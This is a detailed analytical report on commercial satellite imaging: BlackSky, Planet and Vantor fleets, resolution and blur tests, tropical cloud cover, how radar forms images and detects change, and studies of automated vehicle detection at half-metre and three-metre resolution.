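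BlackSky had planned to move faster. Payload, a space news outlet, reported that the company aimed to have a dozen Gen-3 satellites in orbit by the end of 2026, and *BlackSky captures high-quality photos of Earth* (Maruccia, 2025) repeated this plan after the third launch in November 2025. BlackSky then found problems while testing earlier satellites and lowered the target to "eight to nine", according to *BlackSky Trims Gen-3 2026 Deployment Plan* (Wall, 2026). By August the target was eight. O'Toole also told investors in BlackSky's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the next two satellites were on track to launch by the end of September, but the number of satellites rose by only one. BlackSky launched two in the first nine months of the year and would have to launch three in the last quarter to reach eight, so six or seven looks more likely.

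Even five satellites give a customer frequent opportunities for images because of their orbit. The World Meteorological Organization's *BlackSky-23 (Gen3-4)* (2026) lists the fourth satellite at a height of 450 km, in an orbit that reaches 59° north and south. If the other four fly the same way, a rough calculation like the one for Vantor gives three daylight visits a day at the equator, between four and five at 40°, and about ten at the latitude of Moscow. BlackSky claims only "daily" Gen-3 service. The orbit also lets these satellites photograph Scotland or Moscow early and late in the day, which Vantor's mid-inclination Legions cannot do usefully.

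BlackSky advertises "hourly" monitoring as well, but with its older and less sharp Gen-2 satellites.

More Gen-3 satellites are coming, but not all of them will serve BlackSky's own customers. New Zealand's business ministry granted the company a permit for 26 in April 2026 (MBIE's *Permitting decision summary 26 x Global Gen-3* (2026)), and O'Toole said in August that more than 20 were under construction. The company sells some of them outright to foreign governments. BlackSky (2026) announced in September that others will join a planned fleet of fifty satellites backed by investors in France and the United Arab Emirates. The permit and the number under construction are therefore poor guides to how many working satellites BlackSky itself will have at a given date.

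### SkySat, Pelican and what a pixel size leaves out

Planet's oldest satellites for tasking are its SkySats. The first was launched in November 2013, and 21 had been launched by September 2020. Planet's product page now lists about 15 SkySats and three of the newer Pelicans, but it has no exact date and may omit recent launches. It gives a pixel size of 0.5 metres for both.

The US Geological Survey tested whether SkySat's half-metre pixels show half-metre detail. In *System Characterization Report on Planet SkySat*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) measured how far the images spread the light from a single point. The resulting smudge was 3.7 to 4.3 pixels wide at half its peak brightness. It would have been one pixel wide if the camera lost sharpness only by averaging the light within each square pixel.

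Kim and colleagues report several other errors in both metres and pixels, and these imply that each pixel was about 0.81 metres wide. The smudge was therefore about 3.0 to 3.5 metres wide on the ground. Two cars parked side by side, with their centres 2.5 metres apart, would blur into one shape.

Their second measurement was how much contrast would survive between black and white stripes one pixel wide, the finest pattern the pixels could record. The ideal camera would preserve 64% of that contrast. The SkySat images would preserve 0.4 to 0.9%, so the stripes would look plain grey.

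Planet now delivers SkySat images with half-metre pixels, which are smaller than those in the test. If the blur on the ground is unchanged, it covers six or seven of these pixels. This is a worst case, because Planet may have improved the images since the test and also sells a sharpened version.

SkySat is still much sharper than the daily scan. The survey's test of the SuperDove found a blur of about 11 metres, between three and four times SkySat's, whereas the advertised pixel sizes, 3 metres and 0.5 metres, differ by a factor of six. Anyone who relies on the advertised sizes will therefore overestimate how much sharper a SkySat image will be than the coarse image that prompted it.

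The SkySat result cannot be assumed to apply to Legion and Gen-3, which have different telescopes. If their blur were only two pixels wide, it would cover about 0.7 metres on the ground. BlackSky grades Gen-3 images at 5 or better on the 0-to-9 scale that American image analysts use to rate what they can identify in a picture. The grade accounts for blur, so it is more informative than a pixel size, but it comes from the manufacturer.

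Planet is moving to sharper satellites. In September 2026 it opened a factory in Berlin to build Pelicans that it describes as "30-cm resolution class". Planet (2026) says the plant will be able to scale to 60 a year, which is its maximum capacity rather than a production plan. Planet expects to finish the first one by the end of 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *PL Stock Gains Premarket* (2026) reports that the first launch of a Berlin-built Pelican has slipped from late 2026 to early 2027.

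### A look every 15 minutes, at places somebody asked for

Vantor announced two new types of satellite in April 2026. Pulse satellites will take 40-centimetre-class images and are designed for frequent visits. Vantor expects the first ones to be in service as soon as 2027. Vantage satellites will take sharper, 20-centimetre-class images, and the first two could follow as soon as 2029. Vantor says the enlarged fleet will visit places five times as often as it does now, in some cases every 15 minutes.

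Five times 15 visits a day is 75, an increase of 60. A mid-inclination Legion makes about two daylight visits a day to a site at 40° north, so the additional visits would take roughly 30 Pulse satellites in similar orbits. That number is feasible, since Planet operates several times as many Doves, though each Pulse would need a far larger telescope than a Dove's. Sites at the best latitudes would again get more frequent visits than those at the equator, and the 15-minute interval would not apply at night because the cameras need light.

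More frequent visits would make a large difference at a site that somebody is already watching. Trucks that arrive, unload and leave within half an hour will usually escape notice with about 14 visits spread over a long day, but they would appear in one or two pictures with a visit every 15 minutes. An analyst could also follow a convoy out of a base and count how many vehicles went in each direction. Once a daily scan had flagged a new clearing, the wait for a sharp picture in clear daylight would fall from about an hour to a few minutes.

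But the clearing could be in a desert that no customer has asked about. Sixty more passes a day over that desert would make no difference if the satellites were pointed elsewhere each time. How soon such a place gets its first sharp picture depends on how much area the fleet photographs each day, and how much of that capacity the operator uses on places without a buyer. Vantor expects its daily area to grow but gives no figure. If it doubled, photographing all the land once at 30 to 40 centimetres would still take three weeks. Photographing all of it every day would take 43 times the present capacity.

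Vantor sells a monitoring service called Sentry that it says detects changes "across hundreds of locations simultaneously", which gives an idea of how the satellites are meant to be used. Dividing the Earth's land into locations of 100 km² each would give about 1.5 million.

Three other projects could improve coverage of places that nobody has requested, because they are meant to cover wide areas. One is Planet's planned Owl fleet. Another is AROS, a set of satellites that BlackSky is developing to map whole countries and search broad areas. BlackSky aims to launch in 2028 with support from the US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. O'Toole expects several older satellites from other operators to wear out at about that time, so AROS may replace some of the existing wide-area capacity as well as add to it.

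The most ambitious is Merlin, from the imaging company Satellogic. Satellogic (2026) describes it as a system to "remap the entire planet daily at 1-meter resolution", with the first launch planned for the last quarter of 2026 and full operation for the first half of 2027. A daily picture of all the land at 1 metre has nine times as many pixels as PlanetScope's at 3 metres. A lorry 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide would cover about 30 pixels, compared with three or four in a PlanetScope image. If Merlin's cameras record about 30,000 pixels across, as Sentinel-2's and Legion's do, each satellite will photograph a strip 30 km wide, and covering the whole equator every day will take almost 90 satellites. A wider camera would reduce that number. Satellogic plans to reach full operation less than a year after the first launch, while Planet needed about three years to get from its first flock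 of Doves to near-daily coverage.

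## Cloud, darkness and radar satellites

The cameras on Planet, Vantor and BlackSky satellites need daylight and a clear sky. In the humid tropics, cloud can hide the same ground for months, no matter how often a satellite passes over it.

### Waiting for a clear view in the tropics

Flores-Anderson, Cardille and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial and Temporal Availability of Cloud-free Optical Observations in the Tropics*, measured how long these waits last. They used all Landsat 7, Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 images from 2017 to 2021 over 59.4 million km² in 168 countries, an area equal to about 40% of the world's land. For each 30-metre square of ground, they discarded the images in which cloud or its shadow covered it. They recorded the number of clear observations in each year, the longest run of days without one, and the date that run ended.

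| Year | Clear observations at the lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 2018 | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| 2019 | 33 | 49 | 63 |
| 2020 | 34 | 50 | 63 |
| 2021 | 32 | 49 | 63 |

The counts for 2017 and 2018 come mostly from Landsat. They roughly tripled in 2019, when Sentinel-2 began to contribute consistently, so extra passes do increase the number of clear views. A median of 49 a year is about one clear view every seven and a half days.

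Forests had fewer clear observations. *Where and when there are satellite data gaps due to cloud coverage*, a summary of the same work, gives a median for tropical forest of about 12 a year in 2017 and 2018 and about 40 from 2019. About 2 million km² of forest, roughly the area of Mexico, had no clear observations in 2017.

Clear views are also unevenly spread over the year. Flores-Anderson and colleagues looked separately at "deforestation fronts", the regions where people are clearing forest fastest. The longest wait of the year averaged about 120 days in the Oceania front and about 100 days in the Asian one. In the African front, the worst months run from August to November, and by November the average place had gone about 100 days without a clear image. In the South American front, clear views are most likely in October and November and least likely between March and May. A crew that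 started clearing forest at the beginning of one of these long gaps could work for three or four months before any satellite in the study got a clear image.

The team checked its counts by eye at 300 places and found that the automatic filters had missed about 6% of the clear observations. Landsat's filter rejected 23% of the usable views, while Sentinel-2's accepted about 6% too many. In one mountainous place the filters found 32 clear views and a person found 66, apparently because the software misclassified snow as cloud. These errors do not change the overall results much, and they were smallest in the cloudiest areas.

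### Why more passes help only in part

Planet's Doves pass over far more often than Landsat and Sentinel-2, but the benefit depends on how the weather changes from day to day. Suppose a place is clear on 30% of mornings and a satellite passes once a day. If each morning's weather were independent of the last, the first clear picture of a new forest clearing would come an average of 2.8 days after the clearing appeared. Doubling the number of passes would halve that delay, provided each pass had an independent 30% chance of a clear sky.

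Now suppose the weather comes in five-day spells, 30% of them clear and the rest cloudy throughout. The average wait becomes almost 11 days, and a second daily pass shortens it by only about half a day. Real weather lies between these two cases, and a tropical wet season is closer to the second case.

Cloud that builds up at the same hour every day causes a separate problem for satellites with a fixed overpass time. Ten more Doves passing over at 10:15 a.m. would photograph the same cloud as the first. *New generation geostationary satellite observations support seasonality in greenness of the Amazon* used a geostationary weather satellite to count clear views of the Amazon's evergreen forests between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. In February, in the wet season, the average place had 23.6 clear views over the month, but only one when the data were restricted to 10:30 a.m. or to 1:30 p.m. In September,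 in the dry season, it had 58.7, but only 2.5 at 10:30 a.m. and 2.1 at 1:30 p.m.

Neither hour was noticeably better, so the gain came from looking all day. Part of that gain is less useful than it sounds, because several of the 23.6 views could come from one clear afternoon. The weather satellite's pixels are also roughly a kilometre wide, too coarse to show a building site. A sharper camera might do somewhat better at a fixed hour, since it can photograph the ground through small gaps between clouds. King et al. (2013) warn in *Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Clouds Observed by MODIS* that any figure for cloud cover depends heavily on the sensor's resolution.

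Satellites in mid-inclination orbits, such as four of Vantor's Legions and probably BlackSky's Gen-3, can photograph a place through gaps in the cloud that the morning satellites miss, but only if someone has ordered the picture.

### Cloud elsewhere, and the polar night

The rest of the world's land is less cloudy, but still far from clear. NASA's *Cloudy Earth* reports that clouds typically cover about 67% of the Earth's surface. On average, they cover about 55% of the land and 72% of the ocean. *Cloudy Earth* also reports that 30% of skies over land are completely cloud-free, which agrees with the global count by Zhou and colleagues.

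If each morning has a 30% chance of being clear and cloud doesn't persist for long spells, a daily scan would get its first clear picture after about three days on average, plus up to a day for delivery. The wait varies widely with climate. Most mornings are clear in a desert, but in the wet-season Amazon a daily pass at 10:30 may produce one clear view a month.

Darkness prevents the cameras from imaging the far north and south for part of each year. At 70° north, on the Arctic coasts of Norway and Russia, the sun stays below the horizon for about two months. The daily scan stops there for about four months, from about 20 October to 22 February, because even at noon the sun is below the Doves' limit of 10° above the horizon. At 80° north the scan stops for about six months.

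### How radar forms an image

A satellite with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses of microwaves and records their echoes, so it works as well at night as during the day. Cloud droplets are about a thousand times smaller than the wavelength and barely disturb the microwaves, although very heavy rain can weaken the shorter wavelengths.

The radar has to look to one side of its track, as the Alaska Satellite Facility, which distributes radar data, explains in its guide. If it looked straight down, echoes from points equally far to the left and right would arrive at the same moment and the software could not separate them. With the beam pointing to one side, a later echo always means a more distant point. The finest detail in this direction, measured on the ground, is

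c / (2 · B · sin θ)

where c is the speed of light, B the bandwidth of the pulse (the range of frequencies it contains) and θ the angle between the beam and the vertical where it meets the ground. ESA lists a bandwidth of 299 MHz for earlier satellites of ICEYE, a Finnish company that runs the largest commercial radar fleet. At an angle of 30° this gives 1 metre, which is also the detail that ESA states for the sharper images.

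Detail along the track is harder to obtain. ICEYE's antenna is 3.2 metres long and sends waves 3.1 centimetres long, so by the time its beam reaches the ground, some 620 km away, it has spread to about 6 km. Two trucks anywhere within those 6 km would send back echoes in the same pulse. To tell them apart, the radar records thousands of pulses as it flies past. The distance to each truck changes in a slightly different way, and this shows in the timing of the waves. Software then combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them all at once, which is where the word "synthetic" comes from. The finest detail along the track becomes

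λ · R / (2 · L)

where λ is the wavelength, R the distance to the target and L the length of the path along which the radar keeps the target in its beam. With a fixed beam, L is the 6 km mentioned above, and the result is 1.6 metres. If the satellite turns its beam to follow the target for 25 seconds, L grows to about 190 km and the result shrinks to 5 centimetres, again in agreement with ESA's figures.

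ICEYE (2026) announced its fifth generation of satellites in November 2026, with a resolution of 16 centimetres at a bandwidth of 1,200 MHz and, for governments only, 11 centimetres at 1,800 MHz. According to the first formula, both resolutions are possible if the beam meets the ground at about 50° from the vertical. The 11-centimetre resolution also depends on compliance with international radio rules.

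### What radar shows poorly

A radar image is monochrome and records how strongly each patch of ground reflects microwaves back to the satellite. Metal objects and the corners of buildings look bright. Calm water and smooth tarmac look black because they reflect the beam away from the satellite. An analyst cannot use colour to tell fresh soil from dry grass, or a painted roof from bare concrete.

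The images also have a grainy texture called speckle. Each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, such as stones or leaves, which reinforce or cancel each other roughly at random. In an unprocessed image, the brightness of a uniform field varies from pixel to pixel by as much as its average value. Averaging N independent measurements reduces this variation by a factor of √N but also reduces sharpness. For ICEYE's longest recordings, ESA lists an average of 20 measurements, which coarsens the resolution along the track from 5 centimetres to about 1 metre and cuts the variation to about 22% of the average brightness.

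Tall objects appear to lean towards the satellite in radar images, because the radar sorts echoes by distance and the top of a building is closer than its base. When the radar looks down at 25° from the vertical, the top of a 20-metre building appears about 43 metres nearer to the satellite than its base and can cover anything in front of the building. The far side of the building is in shadow and returns no echoes.

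Radar images show moving vehicles in the wrong place. The software works out a target's position along the satellite's track from how its distance to the satellite changes during the recording, and a vehicle's own motion also affects that distance. A lorry driving at 50 km/h directly towards or away from the track would appear roughly half a kilometre from the road.

### Sharp and narrow, or coarse and wide

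Radar operators can change the width and sharpness of an image by steering the beam differently. ESA gives these figures for ICEYE's main modes:

| Mode | Usual scene (km) | Area of one scene (km²) | Detail on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 5 by 5 | 25 | 1 m |
| Extended spot | 15 by 15 | 225 | 1 m |
| Strip | 30 by 50 | 1,500 | 3 m |
| Scan | 100 by 100 | 10,000 | up to 15 m |

In spot mode the satellite keeps its beam on one place to lengthen L, so it does not record the neighbouring ground. During a 25-second recording it travels about 175 km over the ground but records a scene 5 km long. In scan mode it switches the beam between several parallel strips, so each strip gets only part of the recording time and L is shorter.

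Even a radar that never turns its beam can record fine detail only over a limited width of ground. To resolve 1 metre along the track, a satellite moving at 7.6 km a second must send about 7,600 pulses a second. The echoes from one pulse should return before those from the next, which limits the width of the strip. At 25° from the vertical, the limit is about 47 km for 1-metre resolution and rises in proportion for coarser resolutions, though in practice the strips are narrower. NISAR, a joint radar mission of the American and Indian space agencies, partly avoids this limit by sweeping its receiving beam across a much wider strip to follow the echoes as they return.

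Newer ICEYE satellites take sharper pictures than those in ESA's table. ICEYE (2026) claims a resolution of up to 16 centimetres for its fourth generation. Earlier that year, the company put six more satellites into orbit and advertised a resolution of 25 centimetres. The Finnish trade magazine ETN pointed out in *ICEYEn uudet satelliitit tarkentavat 25 senttiin* that the announcement did not include the conditions under which customers would get that resolution, how often the satellites could return or how long delivery would take.

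### The commercial fleets and the public missions

Three companies account for most of the commercial radar images sold in the West. One of them, ICEYE, had launched 84 satellites by 20 October 2026, according to Portal Obronny's *Kolejne satelity ICEYE już na orbicie* (2026), which draws on a company statement. Commercial customers can use fewer than that, because the total includes satellites that ICEYE built for governments, among them four for a Portuguese programme and several for the Polish army. It also includes every satellite since the first launch in 2018, and some of the early ones have probably stopped working.

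Umbra, an American company, launched Umbra-13 and Umbra-14 on 20 October and plans to launch seven more satellites from 2027 (Pacific Coast Business Times, *Umbra plans satellite launch blitz in 2027*, 2026). The numbering suggests that Umbra has at most 14 satellites in orbit. Acadia-10, the newest satellite from Capella, another American company, reached orbit in March (Defense Daily, *Capella Prepares to Validate Mynaric Optical Terminal on Latest SAR Satellite*). The numbers in these names don't show how many of each company's satellites are working.

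The public missions have few satellites but record very wide strips. Europe's Sentinel-1 programme flies two at a time, on opposite sides of the same orbit. Sentinel-1A retired in June 2026, leaving Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D as the current pair, according to ESA's *Time to say goodbye to Sentinel-1A* (2026). NISAR has been in orbit since July 2025. According to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which works on the mission, it will cover nearly all land and ice and pass each spot at the same local time twice every 12 days. It always looks to the left of its track, so it can image all of Antarctica but not the area around the North Pole.

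| System | Satellites | Detail | Width of image | Land area a day (million km²) | Revisit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEYE | 84 launched, including customers' own | 16 cm to 15 m | 5 to 100 km | about 32 at 3 m (illustration, see below) | 20 hours on average at the equator (ESA, undated) |
| Umbra | 14 at most | under 1 m | narrow scenes | – | – |
| Capella | – | under 1 m | narrow scenes | – | – |
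| Sentinel-1 | 2 | about 5 by 20 m | 250 km | about 25 (estimate) | about 6 days |
| NISAR | 1 | 3 to 48 m | 242 km | about 25 (estimate) | about 6 days |

NISAR's width and detail figures come from eoPortal, and its revisit interval comes from NASA. A satellite that maps all 149 million km² of land twice in 12 days averages about 25 million km² a day. Sentinel-1's two satellites would together match this if each mapped all the land once in its 12-day cycle. ICEYE's 20 hours is the interval between opportunities to image a place, and ESA may have calculated it for a smaller fleet than today's.

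Companies use their sharp modes selectively. Umbra (2026) says it supplied more than 100,000 images to the US National Reconnaissance Office in four years, or about 70 a day. If each covered 25 km², the total would be about 1,700 km² a day, or about a thousandth of one per cent of the land. Umbra has other customers, but even a hundred times as many images would leave nearly all the land unrecorded on a given day.

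### Could radar cover all land every day?

Daily coverage at coarse resolution would take about six radar satellites like NISAR. Radar also works in the dark, so NISAR can image the ground at all of its roughly 29 equator crossings a day. Each crossing records a strip 242 km wide, which adds up to about 7,000 km of the equator's 40,000 km. Space agencies have built only one such satellite, and most of its modes are too coarse to show anything smaller than a large building.

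ICEYE's strip mode, with 3-metre detail, is the closest radar equivalent of Planet's daily scan. It records a strip 30 km wide, covering about 210 km² a second. Recording all the land once would take 197 hours of radar time, assuming no overlap between strips. To do this in a day, each of 84 satellites making 15 orbits would have to record for a little over nine minutes an orbit, about a third of its time over land.

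A small satellite can run its radar for only part of each orbit because transmitting takes a lot of power. ICEYE's radar peaks at 3.2 kilowatts on a spacecraft of about 85 kg. If each satellite recorded for two minutes per orbit (an illustrative assumption), the 84 satellites would record about 32 million km² a day, or a fifth of the land. The total would be lower without the satellites that belong to governments or no longer work. ICEYE says its fifth generation can record for twice as long per orbit as any earlier one, but doesn't say how long that is.

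Sending the images down would be harder still. One strip of 1,500 km² makes a file of about 3 gigabytes, so imaging all the land would produce about 300 terabytes a day. At the 140 megabits a second that ESA lists, each of the 84 satellites would need to transmit for about 56 hours every day. The raw recordings may be several times smaller than the finished files, and newer satellites may have faster links. But even if transmission took a fifth of the time, each satellite would need 11 hours of contact with ground stations a day. Laser links could solve much of this problem. Capella is preparing to test one on Acadia-10 at 2.5 gigabits a second, which would cut the 56 hours to about three.

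The present fleet could not image all land every day at 1-metre detail, even with unlimited power and perfect links. That would take 660,000 extended-spot scenes of 225 km² a day, so each of the 84 satellites would have to finish one about every three seconds while over land. By the formula for detail along the track, recording such a scene takes more than four seconds. Daily coverage would therefore need roughly 120 satellites with their radars running the whole time they are over land. ICEYE plans to raise its production from 50 satellites a year to 100 from 2027, so building that many is feasible. However, no radar company appears to be planning to operate a fleet in this way, and all three sell pictures of chosen places.

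### Finding changes between two radar images

The simplest way to compare two radar images is to look for places where the brightness has changed. A new metal roof or a row of parked trucks sends back a strong echo where there was a weak one before. Felled forest also looks different from standing trees, and radar-based forest alerts use this difference. Speckle, the random variation in brightness in both images, makes small changes unreliable. Averaging 20 pixels of 3 metres each reduces the variation to about 22%, but the combined patch is 13 metres across.

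A more sensitive method also compares the phase of the echoes, meaning the point in its cycle at which each returning wave arrives. The software takes a small patch of pixels from both images and calculates the coherence

γ = |Σ s₁ · s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² · Σ|s₂|²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the echoes recorded in each pixel, written as complex numbers that hold both strength and phase, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase. If nothing on the ground has moved, all the pixels agree and γ is close to 1. If a vehicle has driven across the patch and pushed stones and soil about, the phases no longer match and γ falls towards 0, even though the brightness may be the same as before. The method can therefore reveal tyre tracks that are much narrower than a pixel.

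Both images must come from nearly the same position in space, because a different angle also changes the phases. NISAR returns to the same track every 12 days. ICEYE, the manufacturer, says its new fifth-generation satellites can pass over a place from the same angle every day, so that "small changes on the ground stand out". Its announcement includes no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

The wavelength determines where the method works. If the reflecting surfaces in a patch shift at random by a typical distance σ towards or away from the satellite, coherence drops to about

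γ = exp[−½ · (4π · σ / λ)²]

At ICEYE's wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, a shift of 3 millimetres halves the coherence and a shift of 1 centimetre removes almost all of it. Leaves move that far in a light wind, so two ICEYE images of a rainforest have almost no coherence even if nobody has disturbed the trees. At NISAR's wavelength of 24 centimetres, the coherence is still 0.87 after a 1-centimetre shift. The longer waves also penetrate foliage better, but they are less sensitive to small disturbances such as tyre tracks. Rain and drifting sand also lower coherence and can cause false alarms in open country.

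When a whole patch of ground moves together, coherence stays high and the change in phase measures the movement. The wave travels to the ground and back, so a shift of half a wavelength changes the phase by a full cycle. Terra Daily reports that NISAR should resolve shifts of less than an inch in the Earth's crust. A one-inch shift would change the phase of its long waves by about 76°, so the design figure is plausible. Such measurements could show, for example, that the ground above a large tunnel is sinking.

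The wide public missions offer the earliest reliable warning of a new clearing under tropical cloud. If NISAR's two passes in every 12 days are evenly spaced, the next pass comes an average of three days after a clearing begins at a random time, and processing adds to the delay. The clearing would have to be several tens of metres across to stand out from the speckle. A company could then order a 1-metre radar picture, with an opportunity to take it perhaps every 20 hours at the equator. An ordinary camera might not get a clear view of the same forest until the end of the wet season.

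## A test with vehicles at half-metre and three-metre resolution

In *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery*, Van Etten (2024) measured how well a program can find cars and trucks in SkySat images at half-metre resolution and in daily scan images at 3 metres. He works for Planet, which sells both, but he reports the poor scores along with the good ones.

### Colours that do not line up

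A SuperDove photographs the ground in one band of colour after another. A moving car travels some distance between bands, so it appears as a short streak of separate colours, which Van Etten calls a "rainbow". A parked car's colours line up because it is in the same place in every band.

The shift equals the vehicle's speed multiplied by the delay between the bands. With a delay of about 0.8 seconds, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) shifts by 12 metres, or four 3-metre pixels. At 90 km/h the shift is 20 metres, almost seven pixels.

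These distances are large enough to show in a picture that blurs every point to about 11 metres wide. A digger moving at 10 km/h shifts by only 2.2 metres, less than one pixel, and looks the same as a parked one. The effect therefore helps with traffic on fast roads but hardly at all with machines on a building site.

The same relation gives an estimate of speed:

v = p · d / Δt

where p is the width of a pixel, d the length of the streak in pixels and Δt the delay. Each pixel of streak adds about 13 km/h in the 3-metre images. In the SkySat images, where the delay between red and blue is about 0.56 seconds, each pixel adds 3.2 km/h. Van Etten allows an error of 30%, because Planet builds each finished picture from many exposures and does not record which ones it used, so the true delay varies. He also gives 0.8 seconds as the delay between green and blue in one place and between red and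 blue in another, and both are unlikely to be exact. The streak's long axis shows the line of travel, and the order of the colours shows which way along it the vehicle was going.

### Labelling cars that nobody can see

Van Etten labelled the vehicles in the SkySat images by hand, then used three-quarters of the data to train the program and the rest to test it. The paper gives a total of 2,246 cars, although its counts of 1,705 parked and 571 moving cars add up to 2,276.

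The 3-metre images were harder to label, because a person cannot reliably pick out a single car in them. Van Etten looked for places that a SkySat and a Dove had photographed between 0.05 and 3 seconds apart, and found suitable pairs of images over ten populated areas. A car on a highway can travel 60 metres in three seconds, so he could not just copy the labels from the sharp image to the coarse one. He switched back and forth between the two to work out which vehicle had made each streak. This gave him 697 moving vehicles, of which 546 were cars and 151 were trucks or buses. If two cars were driving so close together that their streaks merged, he gave them a single label.

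This method makes the 3-metre test easier than detecting vehicles in real traffic. Van Etten labelled only the streaks that he could see in the coarse image and confirm in the sharp one. Moving cars that left no visible streak were not labelled, so missing them doesn't lower the program's score. The program must therefore detect a smaller share of all moving vehicles than its score suggests.

The program uses a neural network to mark the pixels it classifies as vehicles, then simpler software to record each marked patch as one vehicle. It processes about 60 km² of SkySat imagery or 600 km² of PlanetScope imagery a minute on a single graphics processor.

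### Nearly right totals from mostly wrong detections

At 3 metres, Van Etten could not detect parked vehicles at all. For the others he reports an F1 score and the number of vehicles that the program counted, as a fraction of the true number. If the program reports P vehicles, N are really there and C of its reports are correct, then

F1 = 2C / (P + N)

so the two published figures are enough to work out roughly what the program did with every 100 real vehicles:

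| Images | Vehicles | F1 | Counted | Correct | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkySat, 0.5 m | Parked cars | 0.39 | 103 | 40 | 63 | 60 |
| SkySat, 0.5 m | Moving cars | 0.81 | 102 | 82 | 20 | 18 |
| PlanetScope, 3 m | Moving cars | 0.28 | 85 | 26 | 59 | 74 |
| PlanetScope, 3 m | Moving trucks and buses | 0.49 | 93 | 47 | 46 | 53 |

Most of the individual detections of parked cars are wrong, but the count is only 3% too high because the 63 false detections nearly offset the 60 cars that the program missed. In a summary of the paper, Van Etten claims that the program identifies both parked and moving cars "reliably" in SkySat images. That is fair for moving cars, but for parked cars only the total is reliable.

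Some of the false detections are probably real cars marked slightly out of place. Van Etten accepts a detection only if its overlap with the label is at least a quarter of the total area the two cover. If both are squares 3 metres wide, a detection that is 2 metres off fails the test and counts as both a false detection and a missed car. SkySat's blur, which is at least as wide as these squares, would make such errors common in a full car park.

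Other false detections are things that are not vehicles, and they affect the totals differently. If the number of moving cars in a PlanetScope image falls from 100 to 50 and the false detections are misplaced cars, they halve too, and the count drops from 85 to about 42. If they come from roofs and road markings, all 59 false detections remain, and the count drops only to 72. Errors of this second kind would also add vehicles to the count in an empty landscape.

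The scores are also based on few vehicles. If Van Etten again set aside a quarter of the data, he tested the program on fewer than 40 trucks. He blames the small dataset for the low F1 scores, and a larger study suggests that he is at least partly right. For *Vehicle Detection and Counting from VHR Satellite Images* (2019), Froidevaux, Julier and colleagues labelled 87,000 vehicles, parked and moving, in half-metre pictures of the Paris region from the French Pléiades satellites. Their best combination of two programs found 80.3% of the 2,673 vehicles in a test image, and 81.8% of its detections were correct. This gives an F1 of 0.81, about twice Van Etten's score for parked cars, though the satellite and the scoring were different.

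The errors mostly cancelled out in Paris too. The combined program missed about 527 vehicles and falsely reported about 477, so its total of 2,623 was only 50 below the true number. Developers can bring a total closer to the truth by adjusting the confidence threshold for reporting a vehicle. A threshold that balances the errors in one city may not balance them in another, or in images from another satellite. When Froidevaux and colleagues trained a program on aerial photographs reduced to half-metre pixels, it found almost no cars in the Pléiades images.

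Searching only where vehicles are likely to be can raise the score at 3 metres. Van Etten cites a study of traffic during the Covid-19 pandemic in which Chen and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.68 with PlanetScope images. They searched only the roads on OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, and counted a detection as correct if it overlapped a real vehicle even slightly. Their search would miss vehicles on a road just cut to a new site, because the map would not yet show it.

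### Khartoum in the spring of 2023

Van Etten then ran the 3-metre program on pictures of 280 km² of central Khartoum taken over two and a half months. Civil war broke out in Sudan on 15 April 2023, with much of the fighting in and around the city. He reports a "notable change" in the number of moving vehicles in mid-April, but gives no figure. Their average speed also seemed to fall. For the first few days, vehicles were spread more evenly across directions of travel than before, which may mean that people had abandoned their usual routes.

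Slower vehicles leave shorter streaks, so the program would have found fewer of them even if just as many had been on the road. The change in the count is therefore only a rough measure of how many people stopped driving, but it could still warn that something had happened in the city, whether there were fewer vehicles or slower ones.

Counting over a large area makes up for poor detection of single vehicles. If the program normally counts 1,000 vehicles a day, chance alone would move that number by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), or 3%, so a fall of 20% would stand out. Real counts vary more, for reasons such as weekends and haze, so an analyst needs weeks of earlier pictures to learn what is normal. Planet's archive has them for most places.

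This works much less well for a new base in a desert. Of ten trucks driving there at highway speed, the program might find five. Nobody knows how many false detections it would add, because Van Etten's paired images all came from populated areas. In Khartoum, he also knew the place and date beforehand. A search of the whole world would have to distinguish such a change from those caused by holidays, road closures and cloudy mornings elsewhere.

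### How detection falls off as pixels grow

Van Etten's two sets of images differ in more than pixel size, but an earlier experiment kept everything else the same. In *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018) blurred and shrank 30-centimetre WorldView-3 images to imitate coarser satellites, then trained a separate detector at each pixel size. The scores below are average precision, which averages the detector's precision over different levels of recall and runs from 0 to 1. The lengths are dataset averages.

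| Object (average length) | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 2.4 m | 4.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and other small vehicles (4.7 m) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Trucks and buses (8.8 m) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Small aircraft (13.2 m) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Large aircraft (36.9 m) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

PlanetScope's pixel size falls between those in the last two columns, where the detector misses almost everything except large aircraft. Doubling the pixel size from 0.3 to 0.6 metres lowers the scores very little by comparison. The detector scores lower on trucks than on cars at every pixel size, probably because the training data contained almost seven times as many cars and the truck class included everything from buses to cement mixers.

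Scores were much higher for objects more than about 20 pixels long. Twenty pixels cover 6 metres at 30-centimetre resolution, 10 metres at half-metre resolution and 60 metres at PlanetScope's 3-metre resolution.

Newer detectors do better than these on many kinds of image, but small objects remain hard to detect. Riad and Ovi (2026), in *SkySeaLand*, tested twelve detectors on aircraft, boats, ships and cars. They point out that standard software shrinks wide satellite pictures to a small square before examining them, which loses detail. Cutting the picture into tiles avoids this but takes more computing. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) reports that, with little training data, higher resolution improves detection more than a larger model does.

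### Does sharpening recover real objects?

Software could also sharpen the coarse image, using a technique called super-resolution. A program is trained on many pairs of coarse and sharp pictures to identify which fine details usually go with which coarse patterns, and then adds such details to new coarse pictures.

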